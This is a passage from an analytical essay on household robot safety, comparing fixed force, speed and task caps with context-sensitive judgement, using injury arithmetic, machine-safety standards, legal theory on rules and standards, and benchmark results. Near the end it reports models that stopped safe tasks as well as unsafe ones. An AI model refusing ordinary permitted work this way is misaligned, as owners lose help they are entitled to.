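This is enough for many chores. With a person steering it in a real home, Stretch moved laundry from a dryer to a basket, vacuumed a couch, watered plants and put toys in a box. On its own, it opened drawers and handed objects to people. *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023) also used a Stretch, and reports ten attempts at each of many light tasks. In one home, the robot opened a bathroom closet nine times and closed a kitchen door all ten times, but moved a dining chair only five times. In another home, it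 pulled out a plug six times. The chair and the plug may have needed more force, but a badly placed grip could also explain the failures.

In one test, Stretch could not open heavy doors. *Adaptive Mobile Manipulation for Articulated Objects In the Open World* (2024) compares Stretch, whose arm can hold 1.5 kg, with a robot that engineers assembled for about $25,000 from a sturdier base and an arm that can hold 5 kg. With an expert at the controls, Stretch scored 0 out of 5 on doors with lever handles and 0 out of 5 on doors with knobs, while the stronger robot scored 5 out of 5 on both. These were university doors, which are often heavier than those inside a home. Kemp and colleagues got a Stretch to open an exterior door with a knob by using an optional wrist that can tilt and roll, so dexterity probably explains part of the difference.

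By the seesaw formula, a robot that lifts people has to be much heavier. To hold a 70 kg adult 40 cm beyond its wheels, a robot whose centre of mass is 30 cm behind them has to weigh at least 93 kg. Robear, a prototype nursing robot that the Japanese research institute RIKEN built in 2015, weighed 140 kg. Patient hoists need no heavy counterweight because their long legs roll under the bed, so the person hangs in a sling between the wheels. But a hoist does one slow job with a carer beside it, and its legs would get in the way of a robot that also had to load the dishwasher.

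### What people ask for

People want home robots to do many light chores and a few very demanding ones. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home (2019 version)* (2019), a paper from an annual competition for household robots, reports on polls about what such robots should do. People wanted them to clean toilets and windows, wash dishes by hand, and wash, iron and fold clothes. They also wanted them to open jars, brush the dog and take out the rubbish. Apart from opening jars and perhaps carrying a full rubbish bag, these jobs need skill and patience more than strength.

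For older people, it instead lists help with carrying heavy groceries and standing up, but the competition tested neither. Most of its objects weighed between 75 and 950 grams, about the range from an apple to a full one-litre carton. Engineers who train for such contests learn a lot about tidying but very little about supporting a person getting out of a chair.

Some evidence from disabled people suggests that a weak robot can still be useful. The objects under 1.2 kg in the table come from a list that people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, ranked by how much they wanted a robot to retrieve them. Someone who cannot pick up a dropped phone may gain more from a robot that can lift 1.2 kg than a healthy owner gains from one that can lift 70 kg. Kemp and colleagues also mention a study in which 21 people, three of them with disabilities, remotely steered a Stretch,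 a light robot, to do kitchen tasks. The participants could use the robot in a kitchen, but three disabled participants are too few to represent what disabled people in general want from one.

Companionship and health monitoring need even less force. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a 2025 review of 41 studies on robots for older people, which covered emotional support, communication, physical assistance and health management. The review found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety. A robot that only talks may well improve someone's mood, but it can't carry their shopping upstairs, so these benefits don't show that older people can do without strong robots.

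### When the chore falls back on a person

When a robot refuses a chore, someone still has to do it. If NEO isn't allowed to carry a pot of boiling water, the owner has to carry it past the toddler instead. A healthy parent might do this more safely than any current robot. But an owner with a tremor or weak wrists might be more likely than the robot to spill the water, and may have bought the robot for this kind of job. A ban could therefore make the healthy parent's home safer while making the other owner's home more dangerous.

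If a robot refuses to lift someone, the person who does it instead is likely to get hurt. Injury statistics cover nurses and care workers reasonably well because their employers have to report accidents, but they rarely include a woman who strains her back lifting her father at home. As a rough calculation, suppose she holds half of his 70 kg 40 cm in front of her lower spine. Her back muscles pull only about 5 cm behind the spine, so they have to pull with eight times the force of the load, or roughly 2,700 newtons. Adding the load and the weight of her upper body brings the compression on her lowest disc to about 4,800 newtons. According to American occupational guidance, the risk of injury begins to rise at 3,400 newtons.

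A robot could help without lifting the father by itself. If it took 25 kg of the daughter's share, the compression would drop to about 2,600 newtons. This assumes that the robot takes the weight smoothly and stays upright. If it let go halfway through the lift, she would have to take back that weight without warning and in a bad posture, which could be worse than having no robot.

The same applies on a smaller scale to shopping and furniture. Kemp and colleagues note that Stretch's weight, 23 kg, exceeds American safety guidelines for what one person should lift. NEO's carrying limit is slightly higher, at 25 kg, so if it can carry that much in practice, it could move loads that people should not lift alone. Capping the robot at 5 kg would reduce the danger from dropped loads, but customers would still have to lift anything heavier themselves.

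### Where safety costs usefulness

A cap on force hardly reduces a robot's usefulness for laundry and dishes. Shirts and plates are light, and robots fail at these chores mostly for lack of skill. Figure's robot, for instance, failed in 44% of its runs with toys, towels and beds. Merritt reports that owners who want NEO to vacuum or clean the bathroom need a 1X employee to steer it. Stronger motors would solve neither problem. Better hand control makes a robot more useful and also less likely to drop a plate on someone's foot. A ban on blades means the owner has to put the knives away, but the robot can still do the rest of the dishes.

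The trade-off is milder for shopping, because a weak robot can make more trips. With a 5 kg limit, it could bring in 20 kg of groceries in four trips if the owner had packed them in small bags. This takes longer, but an owner who can rest in the meantime may not mind.

A weak robot cannot get a fallen adult off the floor by making more trips, because the load can't be divided. A machine that lifts a 70 kg person has to apply about 690 newtons to their body, almost five times the 140 newtons that the industrial limits allow on a trapped chest. A sling can spread this force over a large area so that it does no harm, but a simple cap on total force would still forbid the lift. A robot strong and heavy enough to lift an adult without the long legs that steady a hoist would be far more dangerous than NEO if it fell on the person it was lifting.

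A weak robot could still help someone who has fallen. Ambulance crews lift people with cushions that a pump inflates underneath them. A robot with little more strength than Stretch could call a neighbour, bring such a cushion and switch on the pump. It would also have to recognise when the person might have a broken hip, so that it could leave them where they are and call an ambulance.

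## The case for fixing limits in advance

A limit that stops a robot from lifting a fallen adult has a real cost. People who favour fixed limits have to explain why owners should pay it before anyone knows what the robot will do in their homes. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A household robot will sometimes misjudge what is safe.
2. A cap bounds the damage, whatever caused the mistake.
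3. Some of that damage is permanent, and some of it falls on people who never agreed to the risk.
4. The harm that the cap prevents outweighs the usefulness it takes away.
5. Therefore someone should restrict the robot's physical capability before it starts work.

The case for fixing limits in advance is stronger for a cap on arm speed around a toddler than for a ban on handling hot liquids. Most of the disagreement is about whether a limit's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, because this varies so much between limits and between homes.

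### Robots will misjudge

Rachman and colleagues at Google DeepMind based their figure of 100 mistakes a day on a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right. If one in 10,000 of those mistakes could injure someone, the robot would make a dangerous mistake every 100 days, and a fleet of 10,000 robots would make 100 a day. A robot would have to get about 99.99997% of its movements right to make only one mistake of any kind in a year. This arithmetic overstates the danger if the robot corrects its own mistakes, since a fast controller can tighten a grip before anything falls.

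A robot is less likely to catch a mistake that comes from misunderstanding the scene. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never comes near the pitcher, so a collision check finds nothing wrong, and the cord drags the pitcher off the table. They also cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot whose safety system used camera images to work out where it should not go. The robot did not cross the boundaries it had drawn, and the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place.

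One could object that robots are improving quickly, and that a cap will protect hardly anyone if dangerous mistakes become rare enough. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who three years ago would have said that robots would probably not be part of daily life in his lifetime. He now expects them to be within five to ten years.

Tsai and colleagues reply that even a very capable robot will meet tasks it cannot finish, and must then fail without hurting anyone. Owners will also give a better robot riskier chores. A robot that spills half as often per pot but carries ten times as many pots will spill five times as much. The most serious mistakes are the hardest to train away, because real-world training data rarely contain catastrophic failures (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled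 Robots in the Real World*). So robots will probably keep misjudging situations for years, but a cap that makes sense today may not in 2036.

### What it takes to prove a robot safe

Suppose a maker believes its robot's judgement is good enough to do without caps. To prove this from experience, the maker has to run many robots for a long time without a serious injury. If the chance of such an injury in any one hour is p, the chance of n hours without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest injury rate that the clean record still leaves plausible:

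(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

To show that its robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours, the maker needs about 3 million hours without one. A thousand robots working four hours a day would take 750 days to reach that total. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or more than three years. Even this standard is fairly lenient, since 10,000 robots that only just met it and worked four hours a day would seriously injure about 15 people a year.

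Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. To show with 95% confidence that such cars kill no more often than human drivers, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to measure them. A robot maker could likewise show fairly soon that its robots rarely bruise people, while still knowing little about how often they fracture skulls.

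*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this method ignores everything engineers know about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build an autonomous car without many precautions, which justify some confidence in it before its first mile. The post concedes that strong safety claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a clean record depends heavily on confidence beforehand. The objection is sound, but it supports the case for caps, because a cap is one of the precautions that justify early confidence.

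An engineer can check a force cap in an afternoon by having the arm push against a gauge as hard as it can. If weak motors set the limit, the result still holds after a software update. The record of 3 million hours may no longer apply after an update, because the robot can behave differently. But the gauge test proves less than that record, because it measures only force, and predicting injuries from force still depends on pain thresholds measured in healthy adults.

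### What a cap does when the software fails

A robot might squeeze someone because it mistook a child for a cushion, because a joint sensor drifted or because a stranger tricked its control model. If its motors are too weak to press with more than 80 newtons, that limit holds in all three cases. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, assume that some failures are inevitable and that the robot cannot detect them in time. They built a simulator in which researchers can shut down a joint, add noise to a sensor or disable a gripper mid-movement and measure what the robot then hits. For the same reason, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, recommend soft materials and mechanically safe designs, which reduce the consequences when control fails.

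A weak robot can still scald or poison someone. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it. A blueberry weighs about two grams, so no useful cap on force would prevent this. A task ban would help only if the software recognised the blueberry and the child, and limits were proposed because the software sometimes fails to recognise such things. The second premise therefore holds for blows and squeezes, but not for burns, poisoning or choking.

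Speed caps help somewhat with spills. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5 degrees. An emergency stop can therefore spill hot tea on a nearby child. A robot moving at half the speed needs only half the deceleration to stop in the same time, which makes a spill less likely.

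### Why weak motors rank above software limits

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, ranks protective measures. The first is inherently safe design, which a draft revision (ISO, 2025) defines as changing the machine itself to remove a hazard or reduce its risk. The second is safeguarding, which means adding guards or protective devices against the hazards that remain. The third is information for use, which covers warnings, signs and instructions. For a household robot, light arms and weak motors would be inherently safe design, a sensor that stops the arm near people would be a safeguard, and a sticker telling parents to keep children away would be information for use.

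ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), part of an earlier edition, gives the reason for this order. Features of the machine itself are likely to keep working, whereas experience shows that even good safeguards can fail and people sometimes bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. The order makes even more sense in a home. According to OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, both manufacturers and users of machines are expected to reduce the risks. An employer can do this by marking the factory floor and training staff, but a parent using a robot at home may be busy cooking dinner, and a toddler can't read a warning label.

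Software caps are harder to place in this order. IDEC's *How to Reduce Risks*, a guide from a supplier of safety equipment, lists limits on force and speed under inherently safe design. The draft's definition also includes changes to a machine's "operating characteristics", which could cover a speed limit in code. But it puts the requirements for control systems under safeguarding, along with new clauses on remote software updates and cybersecurity. Safeguarding seems the better place for a software cap, because the cap protects people only while the code, the processor and any sensors it relies on are working.

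Engineers therefore rate a safety function as a whole chain, from the sensor through the processing logic to the machine's output, by how often it fails dangerously (*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, 2026). In a factory, the last link can be monitored switches that cut the power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives such switches a rate of about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid in that study has no equivalent last link, and a standing robot may fall if it loses power, so there is no failure rate for its whole chain yet.

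The same team interrupted the humanoid's safety communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but by the formula above they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. The engineers' knowledge of how the mechanism works justifies more confidence than the trials alone. But a motor that cannot push hard doesn't rely on such a mechanism to limit its force, which is the main reason to rank hardware caps above software caps.

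### Permanent harm and people who never agreed

A bad scald, unlike a bruise, can scar a child for life. The child also had no say in buying the robot and benefits little from chores such as folding towels. Supporters of caps conclude that such a harm should count for more than an equal loss of convenience to the owner, who chose the robot and can get rid of it.

Families already expose children to risks the children never agreed to, including kettles, dogs and cars. It would be odd to forbid a robot to carry tea in a home where a tired parent carries it every morning. But parents know roughly how steady their own hands are and can see where the child is, while they cannot inspect the robot's judgement. This justifies more caution with the robot, at least until it has a track record.

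### When a cap pays

ISO defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the two, so that a robot's planner can weigh the result against efficiency. A similar calculation shows when a cap is worthwhile:

p × (S₀ − S₁) > B

Here p is the expected number of dangerous mistakes in a year, S₀ is the average harm per mistake without the cap, S₁ is the average harm per mistake with it, and B is the yearly value of what the robot can no longer do. The figures in the examples below are assumptions, chosen to show how the result depends on them.

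Suppose a family with a toddler has a robot that tidies toys and folds towels for 1,000 hours a year. With its arms moving at up to two metres a second, it injures someone badly enough to need a doctor once in 10,000 hours, or 0.1 times a year, and the family values avoiding each injury at $20,000. Capping the speed at half a metre a second cuts the energy of a top-speed blow to a sixteenth. If that removes 90% of the harm, the cap is worth 0.1 × $18,000 = $1,800 a year. The chores take longer, but they are rarely urgent, so the family might put the loss at $200 a year, a ninth of the benefit.

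The cap would stop being worthwhile only if uncapped robots caused fewer than one injury per 90,000 hours. By the rule of three, the maker would need 270,000 hours without an injury to show this, which a thousand robots working four hours a day would reach in 68 days. The difficulty of proof is therefore a weaker argument for this cap than the 750-day figure suggests. But collecting this evidence would mean letting uncapped robots work around children for more than two months. The maker could instead run capped robots and count how often they hit anyone. This would be far better than guessing how often uncapped robots would hit people, though the count would probably be somewhat too low because people can dodge a slow arm.

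Suppose a man with a tremor lives alone and has his robot carry a pot of boiling water to the sink 300 times a year. If the robot spills on one trip in 200, and only one spill in 50 reaches him because he sits across the room, he can expect 0.03 scalds a year. If a ban on hot liquids forces him to carry the pot himself and he scalds himself once in 1,000 trips, he can expect 0.3. The ban makes scalds ten times as frequent, and he also loses the robot's help.

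If a grandchild moved in and played on the kitchen floor, half of the robot's spills might hit the child. That would be 0.75 scalds a year, more than if the man carried the pot, so the ban would reduce scalds. The robot and the pot are the same in both cases, so a maker who has to decide on the ban in advance needs to know who will be in the kitchen.

The comparison also has to include less restrictive ways of getting the same protection. Nguyen and colleagues criticise blanket no-go zones because they needlessly shrink a robot's workspace. Their robot would carry a bottle of hot water on the side away from a person, so that the water would be less likely to hit anyone if the bottle fell. If this worked reliably, a ban would prevent much less harm than it would with a careless robot.

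### The precautionary principle

Supporters of caps may answer that these numbers are guesses, and that with so little evidence a maker should err on the side of safety. This is the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a well-known version in the Rio Declaration, at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever introduces the risk. For home robots, under a strong version, the caps might stay in place until the maker had its 3 million clean hours.

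Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because there are risks on both sides. If a robot's strength is capped, a daughter may have to lift her father herself, and a man with a tremor may have to carry his own pot. Their injuries are as uncertain as those the robot might cause, and some would be just as permanent. The principle seems to favour caps only when people overlook the risks of capping the robot. Sunstein thinks people do this partly because vivid dangers come to mind more easily. For example, millions may watch a video of a robot kicking a boy, but they are unlikely to see a carer strain her back.

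This objection defeats the strong version, but there is still a more modest argument for caution. When the risks on both sides are unknown, it makes sense to prefer a choice that is easy to reverse. A maker that starts with a software cap can relax it after a year of good data, but it can't undo a skull fracture caused by a robot without one. However, this argument supports software caps over the hardware limits preferred in the ISO order, because weak motors stay weak for the robot's whole life. A maker that builds strong motors and limits them in code can raise the limit later, though the limit is less dependable in the meantime.

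Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes. Household robots don't obviously warrant them, because most accidents would injure one person at a time. A faulty update that reached thousands of homes at once might be an exception. A hardware cap would protect against that much better than a software cap, which the same update could disable.

### False confidence

People may take less care around a robot because it is soft and slow. Sinha and colleagues consider it an advantage that soft materials make users feel safer, but Pagliarani and colleagues warn that an approachable appearance can shape people's expectations before the robot has shown what it can do. Economists have debated a similar effect in cars since 1975, when Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers respond to safety equipment by taking more risks. Later research on seat-belt laws found that the belts saved lives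 anyway.

Even if a speed cap makes parents less careful, it probably still reduces harm overall. If the cap removes 90% of the harm from each blow, parents would have to let their child get in the robot's way ten times as often to cancel that benefit. But a force cap doesn't make a scald any less harmful, so if parents let a toddler play at the robot's feet while it carries tea because its arms are gentle, the cap has made the child less safe. A maker that advertises gentle arms should warn just as clearly that the robot may be carrying something dangerous.

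### The frailest person in any home

A cap strict enough to protect a newborn is too strict for a household of two healthy adults. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that overcautious limits can rule out useful physical contact, and that a robot that only avoids people may stop or back away so often that nobody can work with it. A household robot with such limits might never steady its owner on the stairs.

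A single cap for every home can still be worthwhile on average. Suppose that each year the arm-speed cap costs every home $200, saves $1,800 in the one home in five that has a small child, and saves nothing in the others. The average saving is $360, which exceeds the cost, although four in five homes lose $200. If the cap cost $400, it would no longer be worthwhile as a rule for every home, but it would still be well worth having in homes with small children.

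The maker could fix two limits in advance, a strict one for homes with small children and a looser one for the rest. Both would still be fixed limits, because the robot's own reasoning could not change them. But children also visit homes where none live, and the looser limit would be safe there only if someone remembered to switch to the strict one before each visit.

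## The case for judgement in context

Supporters of judgement in context argue that the danger of a movement depends on who and what is there, so a limit that ignores this will forbid some safe acts and permit some dangerous ones, wherever the maker sets it. If a robot noticed a visiting child and slowed down by itself, nobody would have to remember to switch it to the strict limit. The examples below mostly follow Sinha and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues.

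| The same movement | Harmless if | Dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| Handing someone a snack with peanuts | They have no allergy | They have one |
| Laying a blanket on a space heater | The heater is unplugged and cold | The heater is on |
| Carrying a cup over a laptop | The cup is empty | The cup is full |
| Handing someone a glass | The glass is cool | The glass is very hot |
| Moving a lamp | The cord is free | The cord has caught on a glass pitcher |

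The robot needs about the same force and speed in both columns, so a cap on either has to allow both cases or neither. Avoiding this kind of harm is called semantic safety, because it depends on what things are and what people do with them. Sinha and colleagues think it is infeasible to list in advance every constraint this requires.

The argument is weaker for collisions. A fast-moving arm hurts almost anyone it hits, so speed predicts the harm fairly well without any knowledge of the situation.

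### Rules and standards

Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 30 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive carefully" is a standard. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, which people cannot decide from the words alone. His American critic Lon Fuller replied that even the core can depend on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the rule would stop veterans from putting a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial.

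A rule for a robot might be "never carry hot liquid near a child". This clearly covers a pot of boiling water next to a toddler. It is less clear whether it covers soup in a closed flask, bath water or a fifteen-year-old, and the robot still has to do something in each case. A task ban written in words therefore still requires judgement, which is left to whatever software determines what counts as hot, near and a child. A force cap avoids this because a motor controller can compare 81 newtons with a limit of 80 without having to identify a child.

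The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule generalises from its purpose, so it is usually both over-inclusive (it covers cases where the purpose does not apply) and under-inclusive (it misses cases where the purpose does apply). A restaurant that bans dogs because they disturb guests turns away quiet dogs but does nothing about noisy people. Likewise, a 5 kg payload cap stops a robot from carrying a sack of rice through an empty kitchen but lets it hand a toddler a bottle of bleach.

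Schauer nevertheless defended rules. A rule hardly binds someone who may ignore it whenever its purpose seems not to apply, and people who judge case by case make mistakes. Following a rule that is sometimes wrong can do less harm than trusting a decision-maker who is wrong more often. The case for letting robots use judgement therefore depends largely on how reliable their judgement is.

A rough calculation with assumed figures shows how reliable it has to be. Suppose an owner would like tea 1,000 times, and on 100 of those occasions a small child is in the robot's way. A ban on hot drinks prevents every scald from the robot but also stops 900 safe trips. A robot with judgement refuses to go when it sees a child. If it also refuses 5% of the safe trips by mistake, it makes 855 of them, worth $428 at 50 cents each. Suppose one in 20 trips past a child ends in a scald, which the family values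 avoiding at $20,000. If the robot overlooks a fraction m of the children, the expected harm is:

100 × m × 1/20 × $20,000 = $100,000 × m

Judgement is better than the ban only if the robot notices the child at least 99.6% of the time (m below about 0.43%). For an owner who cannot carry a cup, each trip might be worth $5, and 96% would be enough. A family that values avoiding a child's scald at far more than $20,000 would need a robot that misses the child much less often.

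### When deciding in advance is cheaper

Louis Kaplow, an American economist and legal scholar, asked in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) when each is cheaper. For him the difference is timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while a court works out what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to create, and a standard costs more each time someone has to apply it. This favours rules for situations that come up often in much the same form, and standards for rare and varied ones. A simplified version of his test says that a rule pays if

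n × (c_s − c_r) > F

where n is the number of cases, F is the extra cost of working out the rule in advance, and c_s and c_r are the costs per case of the standard and the rule, including the harm from mistakes. If the rule makes costlier mistakes than case-by-case judgement would, c_r is larger than c_s and no number of cases justifies it.

By Kaplow's test, a maker should fix arm speed near people in advance but leave snagged lamp cords to judgement. Suppose 10,000 home robots each pass close to a person 50 times a day. A speed limit that costs $1 million to test and saves one cent per pass, compared with judging each pass separately, would pay for itself in 200 days. If each robot also meets a lamp cord caught on something breakable once in ten years, the fleet has 1,000 such cases a year. A rule for them that costs $50,000 to work out and saves $1 per case would take 50 years to pay for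 itself, and a home contains many other hazards of this kind.

Judgement is harder and riskier for robots than for courts. A court can take months to decide whether a driver was careful, but a robot has to decide while an object is moving, and its mistakes break things or injure people. But a maker that learns from one robot's mistake can update all the others, much as courts turn a standard into a rule by following precedent.

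### From general knowledge to a movement

To act on its judgement, a robot has to turn general knowledge, such as the fact that water ruins electronics, into motor commands. Some of this knowledge can come from a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that a model uses to assess its plans. Kim and colleagues mention a rule against putting a soft toy on a hot stove. The model still has to recognise the toy and the stove, and ideally it would extend the rule to tea towels. An early project, ASIMOV, explored how to generate and assess such rules.

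*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes a system in which one model plans and another controls the movement, as in Figure's Helix. In the Gemini system, the planner checks whether each step has succeeded. The system is also meant to reason explicitly about safety violations. But a verbal warning does not itself stop the robot's arm, so engineers can add a safety filter that checks each proposed movement and changes it if necessary.

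A common kind of filter uses a control barrier function. This gives the robot's current state a number, h, that is positive while the robot is safe. In a simple case, h is the distance from the robot's hand to a zone it must not enter. The filter limits how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The engineers choose the constant α. If α is 2 per second, the hand may approach the zone at up to 1 metre a second from half a metre away, at up to 0.2 metres a second from 10 cm away, and not at all once it reaches the edge. If the planner's command would move the hand faster than this, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted command.

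The same mathematics works whatever a zone protects, so a model that understands the scene can decide where to put the zones. Tsai and colleagues describe how Lukas Brunke and colleagues did this in experiments with a Franka arm. Their filter restricted the arm differently depending on whether it held a dry sponge or a cup of water. In a kitchen, the same approach stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. A force cap could not have prevented either act, because neither takes unusual force.

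CORE, the system behind the 30 trials with a four-legged robot, applies a similar idea to walking. It infers rules from camera images, finds where they apply and keeps the robot out of those areas. Its remaining failures came from misreading the scene or misplacing a boundary, so better enforcement would not have prevented them. Thirty trials are also too few to show that the enforcement is reliable.

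Kim and colleagues argue that robots need separate layers for judging whether an action is safe in context and for preventing collisions. A filter that only considers distances would not stop a robot from handing someone a knife, while a model that can recognise that danger may be too slow to prevent a collision. Google DeepMind, a leading developer of robot judgement, does not recommend relying on judgement alone either. Its *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* advises developers to use a reasoning model for semantic safety and separate low-level controllers for collisions and force.

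### How well models recognise danger

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on a new benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. To build it, they used AI models to turn injury reports that American emergency departments filed in 2023 into short scenes. Five people labelled each scene, and the team dropped scenes on which the labellers disagreed too much.

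The injury test consists of 319 scenes described in text. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options, rate its severity and say how a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would change the risk. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the right injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions. The top scores were 74% for the effect of an action on the risk and 66% for the severity of the injury that remained. A robot has to choose actions, so these lower scores are more relevant.

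The models were also worse at recognising danger on video than in text. Accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, though the drop was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models then had to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by up to 0.75 seconds on average, and a hand moving at half a metre a second travels almost 40 cm in that time.

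The constraint test has 164 images, each paired with a limit of the robot's body or task. For example, the robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the model has to point to the objects the robot can lift. Pointing to any object that breaks the limit counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, and the best models made the most mistakes about what their gripper could hold. This supports keeping a payload cap in the motor controller, which can measure a load that the model misjudges from a picture.

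Models violated fewer constraints when they had more time to reason, but the extra time is a problem for a moving robot. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, and GPT-5-mini scored 20% below GPT-5 at naming injuries. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on 200 extra examples, which then had the lowest violation rate of all the models. Those examples came from the same process as the test, so the gain could be smaller in a real kitchen.

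Models have improved since then. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's newer planning model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is unsure. These are Google's tests of its own model. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which would seem to include carrying boiling water past a toddler.

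*LEASH* (2026) tested a safety layer that works with models from several companies. In simulation, it reduced GPT-6 Astra's harm rate from 11.23% to zero and raised its rate of safe success from 78.99% to 80.80%, so the extra safety did not come from refusing more tasks. With each of four models (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol), a real robot succeeded safely in 11 of 13 runs and did no harm in the other two. This is a large improvement, but 13 harmless runs are still compatible with a harm rate of about 21%, far above the 0.43% in the tea example. With Grok 4.7, the robot did harm in 5 of 13 runs despite the safety layer, partly because its movements were unstable.

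Other tests from 2026 show that models can perform tasks well and still act unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a simulator study in which control models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but did something unsafe in 18 to 28% of the runs, such as knocking into another object on the way to the stove. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models four unsafe instructions, and four of the models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, which is a low standard for such a request.

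Refusing an openly harmful request is also the easier part of the problem. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that household dangers often arise from changes in the scene while the robot follows a harmless instruction. In these cases, a safeguard that only blocks actions leaves the task unfinished, even though the robot could have removed the hazard and carried on.

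Models can also be too restrictive. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now outdated, stopped every unsafe task but also many safe ones. If a robot refuses safe tasks, such as carrying lukewarm tea, its owner gains little from its judgement.

### The lamp, the cord and the pitcher

The robot that drags a pitcher off a table by a lamp cord shows what good judgement would involve. Tsai and colleagues set two conditions. Protection validity means the constraints the robot is applying match what needs protecting, given the current scene and what has happened before. Protection viability means the robot still has a way to satisfy those constraints.

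A robot that only keeps its arm away from the glass fails the first condition, because it can do that and still break the pitcher. It has to notice that the cord links the lamp to the pitcher and work out that moving the lamp will pull the pitcher over. If it can't see whether the cord runs through the handle, it should look from another angle or ask the owner. If it still can't tell, it should leave the lamp where it is. Tsai and colleagues would count this as a success for safety even though the chore isn't done.

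They also propose a test in which the experimenter repeats a request with the lamp and pitcher in the same places and changes only the route of the cord. A robot that understands the danger should behave differently when the route changes. One that moves the lamp either way has missed the cord or failed to use what it saw, and one that never touches the lamp is too cautious.

The second condition comes down to time and distance. Suppose the cord has 20 cm of slack and the robot moves the lamp at half a metre a second. It takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows down by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is:

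v × t + v²/2a = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5²/(2 × 2) ≈ 0.16 metres

The robot therefore has to notice the cord within the first 4 cm of movement. If the model takes a second to recognise the problem, the lamp will have moved half a metre and the pitcher will be on the floor, even though the model's conclusion was correct. At 0.1 metres a second, the lamp would stop after about 10 cm, with slack left in the cord, so a speed cap can give a slow model enough time to prevent the accident.

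Interruptions can undo both conditions. The robot might notice the cord, put off moving the lamp because its owner calls, and return an hour later having forgotten why it waited. Stopping suddenly can also leave the cord pulled tight. The lamp is a thought experiment, and Tsai and colleagues report no trials of a robot that handles it correctly.

### Rare cases, old information and late stops

Supporters of caps object that the worst accidents will come from situations that the model's training did not cover. Supporters of judgement reply that people who write rules can't foresee these situations either, whereas a model may recognise a new hazard from its general knowledge. Developers can also simulate variations of real accidents, changing how hot a glass is or how slippery a floor is, to find where the model fails. This reply works well for hazards such as peanuts and lamp cords, but less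 well for blows and squeezes, because a weak motor limits their force even if nobody foresaw the cause.

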